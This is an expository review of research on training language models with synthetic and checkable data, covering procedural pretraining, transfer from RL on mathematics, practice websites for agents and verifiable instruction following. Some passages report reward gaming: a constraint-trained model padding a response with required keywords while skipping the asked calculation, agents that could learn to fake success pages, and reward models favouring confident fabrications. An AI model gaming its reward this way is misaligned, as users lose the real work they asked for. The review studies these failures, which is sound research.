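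A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change at once according to a fixed local rule. In Rule 110, each cell is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Starting from 000100, the next rows are 001100, 011100 and 110100. To predict the next row, the model has to apply the rule to each cell and its two neighbours.

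Rule 110 never changes, so a model can store it in its weights. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) prevent this by giving each sequence its own rule. Each grid has 12 × 12 cells with ten possible states each, and a small neural network with random weights determines how each cell changes. The model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids in a sequence to predict the later ones.

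### A small dose before text

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of sequence, including brackets, Rule 110 and simple list operations. They trained tiny two-layer models on one kind of sequence and then on a test task. The table shows some of the results, as average accuracy in percent over ten runs. Among the list operations, "Set" removes duplicates from a list, "Union" combines two lists without duplicates, and "Sort" puts a list in order. Among the test tasks, "recall" means finding the value that belongs to a given marker among 30 pairs, and "addition" uses ten-digit numbers written backwards.

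| First trained on | Recall | Addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3 | 35.7 | 56.3 |
| Nested brackets, 8 types | 93.6 | 48.9 | 98.7 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 91.1 | 76.9 |
| Set | 18.9 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Union | 9.8 | 50.8 | 16.9 |

Training on brackets raised recall enormously, which makes sense given what brackets require the model to remember. Most of the other changes in the table are losses, some severe. The gain from Rule 110 on addition is uncertain because results varied widely between runs, and the gain is only about 1.6 standard errors. A model this small may have little room for a new skill once it has specialised in another.

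The effects on larger models and ordinary data were more consistently positive. Jiang and colleagues trained models of about 124 million parameters on web text, computer code with comments, and informal mathematics (school-style questions and answers). As few as 2 to 4 million tokens of Set, Sort or Union were enough to beat ordinary training; 2.1 million tokens is 0.3% of the web text, 0.2% of the code and 0.1% of the mathematics. With a short abstract phase, the models matched ordinary training using 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. The mathematics result is the smallest and the least surprising, since a program generated those questions too.

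The benefit persisted in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which needed 66% of the web text and 75% of the code. These savings sound larger than the difference between the finished models. With the full amount of web text, the abstract phase lowered this model's *perplexity* from 28.8 to 27.3, or about 5%. (A perplexity of 28.8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 28.8 equally likely ones.) Late in training, models improve so slowly that even a small gain takes a lot of data.

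The advantage persisted after fine-tuning on narrower tasks, but it was modest. After fine-tuning on Python code, accuracy at completing programs was 62.1% with the abstract phase and 60.5% without it. Without fine-tuning, scores on two multiple-choice tests of science and common sense were each less than a point higher with the abstract phase. In a test of writing short programs, the 124-million-parameter model trained with the abstract phase solved a few problems, while the model trained without it solved none in up to 80 attempts.

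### Which layers carry the benefit

A language model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process each position separately. Jiang and colleagues tested which kind matters by keeping the trained weights in one kind and resetting the other to random values. For code without comments, keeping only the attention layers worked best. For natural language, keeping only the MLP layers worked better, and the model needed 42% of the web text instead of 55%. Commented code and informal mathematics, which mix language with formal structure, did best with both.

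Lee and colleagues found nearly the opposite for language. With their cellular automata, resetting the attention layers did the most damage on both web text and code, and keeping the MLP layers made results on web text worse. The two teams used different sequences, so which layers hold the benefit probably depends on what the model learns from them. Automata with changing rules give a model a lot of practice at comparing distant positions, which is what attention layers do.

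In either case, the model seems to learn more than a useful scale for its weights. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, most of the benefit on the small test tasks disappeared.

### Before, during or after language

Abstract data can also go into the same training run as text. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) provides generators for this purpose, covering planning, formal logic, grammar, cause and effect, and equations. It has fewer task families than Reasoning Gym, but each is meant to be broader. For instance, Reasoning Gym includes the Tower of Hanoi, whereas Reasoning Core generates planning worlds, each with its own possible actions. External programs such as theorem provers check the answers, and some examples include a worked solution.

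The models were trained on 500 million tokens of ordinary data, plus symbolic data equal to between 10% and 100% of that amount. Adding symbolic data raised the probability they assigned to the correct answers on 15 reasoning tasks, and slightly improved their prediction of ordinary text. Adding 50% worked best. This made a third of all the training data symbolic, far more than the 0.3% that Jiang and colleagues used.

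However, the models with symbolic data also trained for longer, on 750 million tokens at the best setting compared with 500 million for the baseline. The study didn't include a baseline trained on an extra 250 million tokens of text, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The models had fewer than 70 million parameters, too small for accuracy to be a useful measure, so we don't know whether they would have answered more questions correctly. Lacombe and colleagues also say they haven't tested transfer to less formal work such as legal reasoning.

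Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, tested whether the timing of abstract training matters. In their task, Stack, the model reads a series of instructions to put symbols on a pile or take the top one off, and must work out what is left. For example, "Add A, add B, remove, add C" leaves A and C. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on Stack before, partway through or after its language training, then fine-tuned it on questions that take several steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace.

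Stack training at the start helped most. It raised the score on MuSiQue, the benchmark hardest to answer by shortcuts, by 3.9 points out of 100, although the model was no better at predicting text. Training partway through helped less, and training afterwards gave no average gain. Stack training helped only on questions where each step depends on the one before, with no consistent gain on questions that compare separate facts. Replacing the stack with a queue, where the oldest symbol leaves first, removed the benefit.

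The comparison between training on Stack before text and after it is not quite fair. A model trained on Stack first then sees billions of tokens of text, which can undo whatever doesn't help, while a model trained on it last is tested immediately and may have lost some of its language ability. The partway result is better evidence that timing matters, because that model did return to text and still gained less.

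### Larger models and longer training

Most of these experiments stop well before a model would normally finish training, and an early advantage may fade. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on formal logical derivations and then on about 100 billion tokens of text. It reached 87.4% accuracy on 17 basic language tasks, compared with 77.3% for ordinary training, but its perplexity was only 1% lower. The choice of tasks somewhat favours the method, because the team kept only those that at least one model with an abstract training phase had learned to 80% accuracy, which would exclude any task that only the ordinary model learned.

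In the largest test, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, a phase of training on shuffled brackets raised the average over ten benchmarks by 1.3 points, while an equally long phase of extra text raised it by only 0.2. In a longer run, the model with the bracket phase scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points. That figure comes from a single pair of runs, so it is only weak evidence that the benefit continues at this size.

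Hu and colleagues had suggested that training on brackets prepares a model for grammar, which also has nested structure. In the larger experiments, grammar scores did not improve reliably, but the models got better at repeating a list from earlier in the text. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that models trained on brackets learn to find things far back in their context. This fits the recall results in tiny models, but it can't be the whole explanation. At 3 billion parameters, recall improved with one of their four text mixtures while benchmark scores did not.

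They also found that training on Set, one of the most useful tasks for Jiang and colleagues, lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. They attribute the drop to Set only requiring a model to remember whether a symbol has appeared, not where. The amount of Set data may matter just as much. They trained on roughly a billion tokens, while Jiang and colleagues needed only a few million and found that Set transferred less well once a model had learned it too thoroughly.

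None of these experiments reaches the scale of leading models, which train on tens of trillions of tokens. The 7-billion-parameter run used 75.5 billion. The tests were also narrow: text prediction, short answers, multiple-choice questions and small programs. The results show that abstract data can make later learning faster and sometimes better. No team tested whether the models give better advice or notice when a question leaves out something important. Better recall might help a model use a long document, but judging which parts matter is a different skill.

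### Learning to reason before language

*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for starting early. They argue that a model trained to predict human text can often succeed by picking up which words tend to occur together, without learning the reasoning behind them. The model's reasoning then stays tied to familiar ways of expressing a problem, and later reinforcement learning can't easily change this because it usually penalizes drifting from the starting model. They propose starting with reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks that use few symbols, and adding language later.

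Researchers asked models to write simple programs in two very unusual programming languages, with the rules explained in the prompt, and cited the results as evidence that reasoning overfits to familiar text. In one of the languages, OpenAI's o1 sorted five items correctly 1% of the time, and the other five models never did. These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

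Han and colleagues' second experiment used Go on a small board. A program that learned by reinforcement learning alone won 66% of games against one that had first imitated expert players, and 92% when the penalty for drifting was stricter. They accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both programs could end up equally good. Go also has simple rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn it from scratch, which is far harder with language.

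The third experiment supports a narrower claim. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model had to pick which of four vectors was at right angles to a given one. Reinforcement learning alone raised its test accuracy from 89% to 93%, but accuracy fell to 80% when the team first trained the model to imitate answers without reasoning. Both versions of the model had already learned language, so the harm came from the imitation training. If anything, the rise to 93% shows that reasoning can still improve after a model has learned language.

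The pretraining results support Han and colleagues' view of timing, since Stack training helped most when it came first. But they don't support the claim that reasoning learned later is stuck. In the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch, reinforcement learning after pretraining extended familiar operations to much longer problems. The results also don't test the remedy that Han and colleagues propose, because every abstract phase described here used next-symbol prediction, the method they blame for shallow reasoning. That includes the phase in Lee and colleagues' study, which Han co-led.

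A direct test would train one copy of a model on synthetic tasks with reinforcement learning before language training and another copy after it, then have both write programs in a programming language neither had seen. Han and colleagues themselves warn that such an early phase could be too narrow to transfer. In the tiny models, practice at one list operation ruined sorting, which suggests that this risk is real.

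## From checkable problems to documents, conversation and agent work

People use language models mostly to answer questions about documents, hold conversations and, increasingly, carry out tasks on websites and in other software. These uses differ in how much a program can check. A question about a report may have one short right answer, and a program can often check whether an order on a shopping site went through, but nobody can write a program that checks whether advice is good. The evidence that training on checkable problems carries over is strongest for documents and weakest for conversation.

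### Fictional families and real documents

Many questions about documents are *multi-hop*, meaning that a reader has to find one fact to look up the next. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn to answer such questions by training on invented worlds. One of their generators, PhantomWiki, makes up 25 people and writes a short encyclopedia-style article about each, covering personal details, family and friends. It then writes questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The prompt includes all 25 articles, so the model needs no outside knowledge. It has to find everyone who likes birdwatching, then all their friends, then the friends' nephews. The longest questions take nine steps.

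A question can have several right answers, so the reward is an F1 score, which gives partial credit. Suppose there are three such nephews, and the model gives two names, one of them right. Half of its answer is correct, and it has found a third of the nephews. F1 combines the two shares:

2 × (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

Kabra and colleagues trained four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on PhantomWiki, using 10,000 questions each time. For comparison, they trained copies on arithmetic stories from a generator called GSM-∞, on puzzles about how two people in a family tree are related, and on Knights and Knaves. They tested the models on five benchmarks of multi-hop questions, built mostly from Wikipedia, with irrelevant paragraphs mixed in. All four kinds of training improved the results. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained the most, with relative increases in F1 of 56% to 131%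 after training on PhantomWiki. Those percentages are large partly because its F1 started low, at 0.36 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MuSiQue.

The gains can't come from new facts, because everyone in the training data is fictional. The models also improved on generated questions that needed more steps than any in training, and their reasoning on real questions included more of the correct intermediate answers. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the models learned to combine pieces of knowledge. That may be right for PhantomWiki, but training on Knights and Knaves and arithmetic stories also helped, and neither involves documents. So some of the benefit is probably more general, such as keeping track of the information in the prompt and finishing the answer.

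To measure how much of the effect came from format, the team trained other copies of the model with a reward that checked only whether the answer was inside the right tags. They also trained copies with supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions that GSM-∞ produces from templates. The table gives F1 scores on HotpotQA, each with a standard error of about 0.02.

| Model | Before | Reward for format only | Imitating GSM-∞ solutions | Reinforcement learning on GSM-∞ |
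|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Format explains little of the smaller model's gain. Kabra and colleagues say the same of the larger model, but the format reward alone accounted for 0.05 of its 0.07 gain from arithmetic. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, went from 0.02 to 0.43 when it learned only the tags.

Imitation raised the smaller model's accuracy on the arithmetic problems in GSM-∞ from 2% to 77%, compared with 65% for reinforcement learning. But it added only 0.04 on HotpotQA, and the larger model got slightly worse. A model can reproduce template solutions by learning their fixed wording, whereas reinforcement learning requires it to write its own reasoning and find out what works. Imitating the puzzle solutions that Maniparambil and colleagues used did help with mathematics, probably because those solutions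 contained habits that templates lack, such as backtracking.

Models trained on a benchmark's own training questions still did better on that benchmark than models trained on PhantomWiki's generated worlds. The results were also less consistent for two larger models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. These models started from higher scores, but memory limits also forced the team to sample 8 or 4 answers per question instead of 16, so we can't tell whether size was the reason.

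### What mathematics training does to other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a broader question in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. They trained two others to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one with that model's long reasoning and one without it. They tested the copies on mathematics, other kinds of reasoning (science, code, planning and medicine) and tasks they call non-reasoning.

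They summarise the results in a *transferability index*. For each benchmark, they calculate the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the starting score. They then average the relative gains within each group:

index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 100 means that the other group improved by the same proportion as mathematics, and a negative index means that it got worse. The copy trained by reinforcement learning has an index of 29 for non-reasoning tasks. The table shows the scores behind that figure, in percent. The last column is for the copy that imitated long reasoning.

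| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After reinforcement learning | Relative gain | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | +182% | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | +9% | 38.2 |
| IFEval | Instructions with checkable constraints | 69.2 | 70.0 | +1% | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | Recognising made-up statements | 35.7 | 40.7 | +14% | 2.3 |

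The four relative gains outside reasoning average 52%, and those in mathematics average 176%, which gives the index of 29 (52/176). But CoQA alone supplies about 88% of the non-reasoning gain, and without it the index would be under 5. CoQA's answers are in the passage, so a 14-billion-parameter model that gets only 10% right is probably answering in the wrong form. Instruction following, which is closer to what users want from an assistant, hardly changed.

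The index for other reasoning tasks has the same weakness. About 87% of its gain comes from a planning benchmark, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Both imitation copies reached about 69% on it, so almost any training seems to have fixed whatever held the base model back. The individual scores are also safer to use than the paper's averages, because the four scores in this group average 51.0, while the paper's reported average is 60.0.

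Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also make a model that forgot less look worse. The copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning lost an average of 45% on the non-reasoning tasks, while the copy that imitated long reasoning lost 65%. But the first copy's index is −250, about six times worse than the second's −41, because it gained much less in mathematics.

The difference between imitation and reinforcement learning is much better supported. Imitation lowered every score in the table, while reinforcement learning lowered none. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so each update tends to stay close to what the model already does. On the IFEval prompts, the copy trained by reinforcement learning had drifted from the base model by 0.019 in KL, compared with 0.283 for the copy that imitated short solutions. When asked for an email telling a boss that the writer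 was quitting, the copy that had imitated long reasoning filled its response with words like "Wait" and "Hmm", which are useful for working through a competition problem but not for writing this email.

### Why another study found no general gain

Shortly before that study, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, code, or questions that need specialist knowledge. They tested the copies on 16 benchmarks, including medical, legal and financial questions. No copy improved significantly outside its own domain. The one trained on mathematics gained 3.1 percentage points on mathematics and lost 1.8 points on everything else.

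"Everything else" includes both code, where mathematics training helped, and knowledge questions, where it made the model worse. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to structure. Mathematics and code both proceed by fixed logical steps, while a legal question may require someone to interpret a long document or weigh conflicting evidence. Their third copy of the model, trained on knowledge questions, complicates that explanation because it got better at mathematics but worse at other knowledge questions.

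Much of the disagreement comes from the starting models. Huan and colleagues started with a base model fresh from pretraining, which could gain a lot just from learning how to answer. Hu and colleagues' model had already made those easy gains by learning to reason in imitation of DeepSeek-R1. When they repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had not had that preparation, it gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, both statistically significant. Hu and colleagues emphasise that, for both models, the mathematics result is about 5 points better than the result elsewhere. But the two studies disagree about the effect outside mathematics, which was a loss for Hu and colleagues' first model and a gain for Llama.

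They also combine their results differently. Hu and colleagues pool all the questions, so the largest benchmarks count most, while Huan and colleagues average percentages, so the benchmarks with the lowest starting scores count most. Neither method corrects for scores that mainly reflect the form of the answers. Hu and colleagues also compared 18 existing models with the versions they started from, and the changes outside the training domain ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. One model trained on financial problems fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, whose questions can be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". Guessing would get about a third of them right, so neither score is a good measure of medical knowledge.

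Evidence from both studies suggests that reinforcement learning on mathematics helps with related subjects such as code, and helps models that haven't yet learned to answer properly. There is little evidence that it improves legal or medical judgement.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

RLHF, the usual training for conversation, differs from RLVR in both the prompts and the reward, so comparing two finished models can't show which difference matters. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and settings. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or chat requests, such as a teacher asking for help with a science project. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer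 with a known one, or from a reward model that scored the whole response without access to a known answer.

They measured conversation with two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges each response against one from an older version of GPT-4. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, and AlpacaEval adjusts it for response length. HumanEval tests the ability to write short programs.

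| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
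| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The type of training made little difference to mathematics scores. The chat-trained copy got only three fewer questions right on MATH500 than the copy trained on mathematics with a checker, even though just 4.4% of the chat prompts involved mathematics. The mathematics copy had a clearer lead only on the AIME, where it scored 14.3% against 11.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may itself recognise sound reasoning. The similar scores also fit the earlier evidence that training brings out ability the model already has, since two very different kinds of training led to about the same mathematical performance.

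Fixing format errors explains little of the gain on MATH500, because the untrained model made them in only 1.8% of its answers. However, Yin and colleagues counted responses that got stuck repeating themselves as reasoning errors, so a model that only learned to stop repeating itself would seem to reason better.

Both the prompts and the reward affected performance in conversation, and each had a larger effect when the other was suitable. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics, but 12.7 when they covered many subjects. Moving from mathematics to many subjects added 5.2 points with the checker and 13.5 with the reward model. With the reward model, moving on to chat prompts added another 13.4. This makes sense because two correct answers to a mathematics problem give a reward model few differences to score, while two replies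 to the teacher could differ in almost every way.

The table has no row for chat prompts with a checker, because those prompts have no known answers to check. Adding more questions with checkable answers doesn't seem to make up for this. Another team used a checker to train General-Reasoner-4B from the same base model on 46 times as many prompts, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

Mathematics training with a checker still raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, but this gain may overstate the transfer to conversation, because the untrained model had never learned to chat. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of its responses ran to the 4,096-token limit, and only 3% did after mathematics training. Any training that teaches a model to answer and then stop should win it many more comparisons.

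Yin and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are therefore a better test, because that model could already hold a conversation.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Many subjects with a checker | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Mathematics with a reward model | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Chat with a reward model | 35.1 | 45.9 |

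Checkers barely improved conversation here. The reward model helped even on mathematics prompts, presumably because it also scores how clearly a response explains the answer.

Developers can combine both kinds of training, but the order matters. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with a checker and then on chat with the reward model. It scored 83.2% on MATH500, the highest of their runs at that size, and 48.8 on AlpacaEval. When the mathematics training came after the chat training instead, it lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, so checkable training can also undo some of what a model has learned about conversation. These two-stage runs had twice as much training as the others, and Yin and colleagues repeated only one of their setups with a second random seed, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

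### What the judges measure

The chat-trained model's score on AlpacaEval depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, it scored 61.2, which suggests that it gives better answers than GPT-4 Turbo, the model it is compared with. When Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the same model, it scored 21.9. The score of the copy trained on mathematics with a checker fell from 29.9 to 8.9. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, and under both the chat-trained copy beat GPT-4 Turbo at least twice as often as the mathematics-trained copy did. So the comparison between training methods is fairly robust, but we can't tell from the scores how good either model is.

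Judges may also favour long and heavily formatted responses. The chat-trained copy's typical response on AlpacaEval was 729 tokens, compared with about 440 for the copies trained with checkers. But length and formatting explain little of the difference in Arena-Hard scores between the chat-trained and mathematics copies. Adjusting for them lowered the chat-trained copy's score only from 79.4 to 77.0, and the mathematics copy's from 64.2 to 62.8.

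The reward model and the judges may also share less visible biases, which are harder to rule out. All of them score a response only by reading it. If they all score a confident, thorough answer above a more accurate one that admits doubt, training on the reward model will raise the judges' scores without making the answers more helpful. One chat prompt is a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A reply that lists five pleasant hotels with prices would probably score well, even if a traveller would find that the hotels don't exist or the prices are wrong.

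The tests also end after a single response, so they can't show whether a model notices over several turns that it has misunderstood someone. Noticing this is a large part of being good at conversation.

### Practice websites

An agent's work on websites is easier to check than conversation. The agent chooses its own steps, but a program can check the result, such as whether the right item is in the basket. Developers can't let an untrained agent act on real shop and bank sites, so they build practice sites, often with the help of a language model.

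Such sites can look convincing and still not work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 sites in six areas, including shopping, banking and healthcare, and found that only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. Some pages lacked a button that the task required, some links led nowhere, and some products had different prices on different pages. An agent is penalised for failing an impossible task and may learn to avoid correct steps. The team wrote a system to find and repair these faults, which raised the share of possible tasks to 94.8%. Missing steps and controls were rarer than faulty content but did more harm to learning.

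The agent receives a reward after every step:

reward = completion + 0.5 × progress − 0.2 × rejection − 0.01

Completion is 1 if the task is now finished. Progress is the change in the share of the task's conditions that are met, and rejection is 1 if the site rejects an invalid update. Suppose an order has four equally important conditions, such as choosing the right product and entering a valid address. A step that meets one of the first three earns 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.115, where the 0.01 deduction discourages unnecessary steps. The step that meets the last condition also finishes the task, so it earns 1.115.

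The program checks these conditions in the site's database wherever it can, because a page may show an order as placed when the database contains no order. When the team had a language model estimate progress from the pages alone, the model overestimated it in cases like this. An agent trained on those estimates could learn to produce pages that look like success.

After training, the team tested the agent on three existing benchmarks without further training on them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

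| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress as well | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

The skills carried over to sites the team had not built, and both the repairs and the extra rewards helped. The gain was smallest on WebArena, where the agent still failed more than 80% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that the other two benchmarks are more like the practice sites than WebArena is.

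Applying these figures to language models would be risky. The agent was a network with fewer than 10 million parameters that picked from a list of possible clicks and entries, so it had no knowledge from pretraining. A large model might gain less, because it already knows how websites work, or more, because it can understand what a task is for. All three benchmarks also check success automatically, so they can show that an agent can buy a particular jacket, but not that it would choose a good present for somebody's father.

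### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

If training on checkable problems mostly improves checkable work, models trained heavily this way should become better at that work than at open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think this is happening, and describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This gap supports their broader argument that people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will, though they expect those capabilities to transform society eventually.

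METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published some of the most direct evidence. It measures progress by how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete. In November 2026, it added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

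This is good evidence of a gap, because experts judged whether the work was useful to them. It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing that would require results from older models on the same open-ended tasks, and the tasks are new.

Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate how well AI does on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated task length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But the estimates are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, not measured on the same tasks. Real work also differs from benchmarks in ways other than whether a program can check the result. The request may be vague, or a colleague may know something necessary that isn't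 written down.

The best evidence against a fixed gap comes from the prompt-and-reward experiment. Using chat prompts and a reward model, Yin and colleagues raised the AlpacaEval score by 57 points, with no sign of levelling off. The score was 34.8 with 1,000 prompts, 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000. Over the same range, MATH500 rose only from 76.4% to 79.2%. The larger sets also brought more training steps, so the extra prompts may not explain the whole gain. Even so, open-ended performance can improve quickly when training rewards it. On this view, models lag at open-ended work because developers have had better rewards for mathematics and code, and better reward models would narrow the gap.

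These results are compatible with METR's because the two tests set very different standards. AlpacaEval measures which of two replies a language model prefers, while METR asked whether its researchers could use the result. A reward model for everyday replies is fairly easy to train, because plenty of people can say which of two replies they like better. But few people can tell whether a new AI evaluation is any good, and they may need days to find out. Training for such work may therefore be limited by the supply of expert judgement, which generating more puzzles won't increase.

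The controlled experiments also leave out the models this debate is mainly about, since the largest model that any of these five teams trained had 14 billion parameters. The effect of size also differed between studies. Kabra and colleagues found less consistent transfer in their larger models. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of chat training in conversation was about as large at 8 billion parameters as at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues compared existing models of different sizes and found that gains inside the training domain grew faster with size than gains outside it. If that pattern continued up to the leading models, it would produce the kind of chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe, but those models also train on human preferences, which may counteract it.

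## From checkable constraints to following instructions in general

Developers who train a model on checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a required phrase, hope it will also meet constraints that were not in its training, without making its responses worse. They also hope it will learn whose instructions to follow when instructions conflict.

### How a program checks an instruction

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known test, IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as using no commas, writing at least a certain number of sentences, or giving the response a title in double angle brackets. IFEval excludes requests such as writing in a funny tone, because no program could settle whether a response complies.

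The strict check runs on the response exactly as the model wrote it, so it sometimes fails a response that any reader would accept. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts those words in bold, the formatting marks prevent a match. The loose check therefore tests eight versions of the response: the original, and every combination of removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line. The response passes if any version does. But this can also pass a response that breaks the rule. With a 500-word limit, for example, a 505-word response passes if its first line has ten words.

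Neither check measures the quality of the response. In one IFEval prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. A response with the wrong name would pass as easily as one with the right name.

### Constraints the model has not seen

In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 77% of the IFEval prompts under the strict check. Two years later, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraints, which developers often use to generate training data. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), they introduced IFBench, a test with 58 other constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

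The lower scores don't prove overfitting, because the team deliberately chose difficult constraints. A separate experiment gives more direct evidence. The team kept the same types of constraint but changed the numbers between training and testing, for example by training models on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing them on limits of 1 to 20. These models did worse than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. A model's ability to follow an instruction like "at most 30 sentences" therefore depends partly on the numbers it was trained on.

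Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 training constraints, called IFTrain, which don't overlap with IFBench. They added these and the IFEval constraints to ordinary requests and trained models with GRPO, giving a reward for each constraint a response met. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 project. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses in conversation.

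| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The 19-point rise on IFBench shows that constraint training transfers to constraints the model hasn't seen. Its success rate on constraints about individual words rose from 7% to 48%. The test constraints are not very different from the training ones, though, since the same team designed both sets around skills such as counting and copying. Variety also helped, as models trained on five or six constraints per prompt did better than those trained on up to three, even though no test prompt has more than three.

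### Meeting the constraint and missing the request

The same training lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12 points. An example from Pyatkin and colleagues shows how a model can score well on constraints while becoming less useful. The task was to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, in a response with at least 972 words, several highlighted passages, four keywords and five uses of the word "interview". The trained model repeated the required words in bold over and over and calculated nothing.

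Some constraints conflict with the request. A tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice will be strange, however well someone writes it. But the constraints in the flower shop example allow a correct answer, and the model left it out because the reward didn't depend on including it.

To fix this, the team added a reward model. A response that met at least one constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5.

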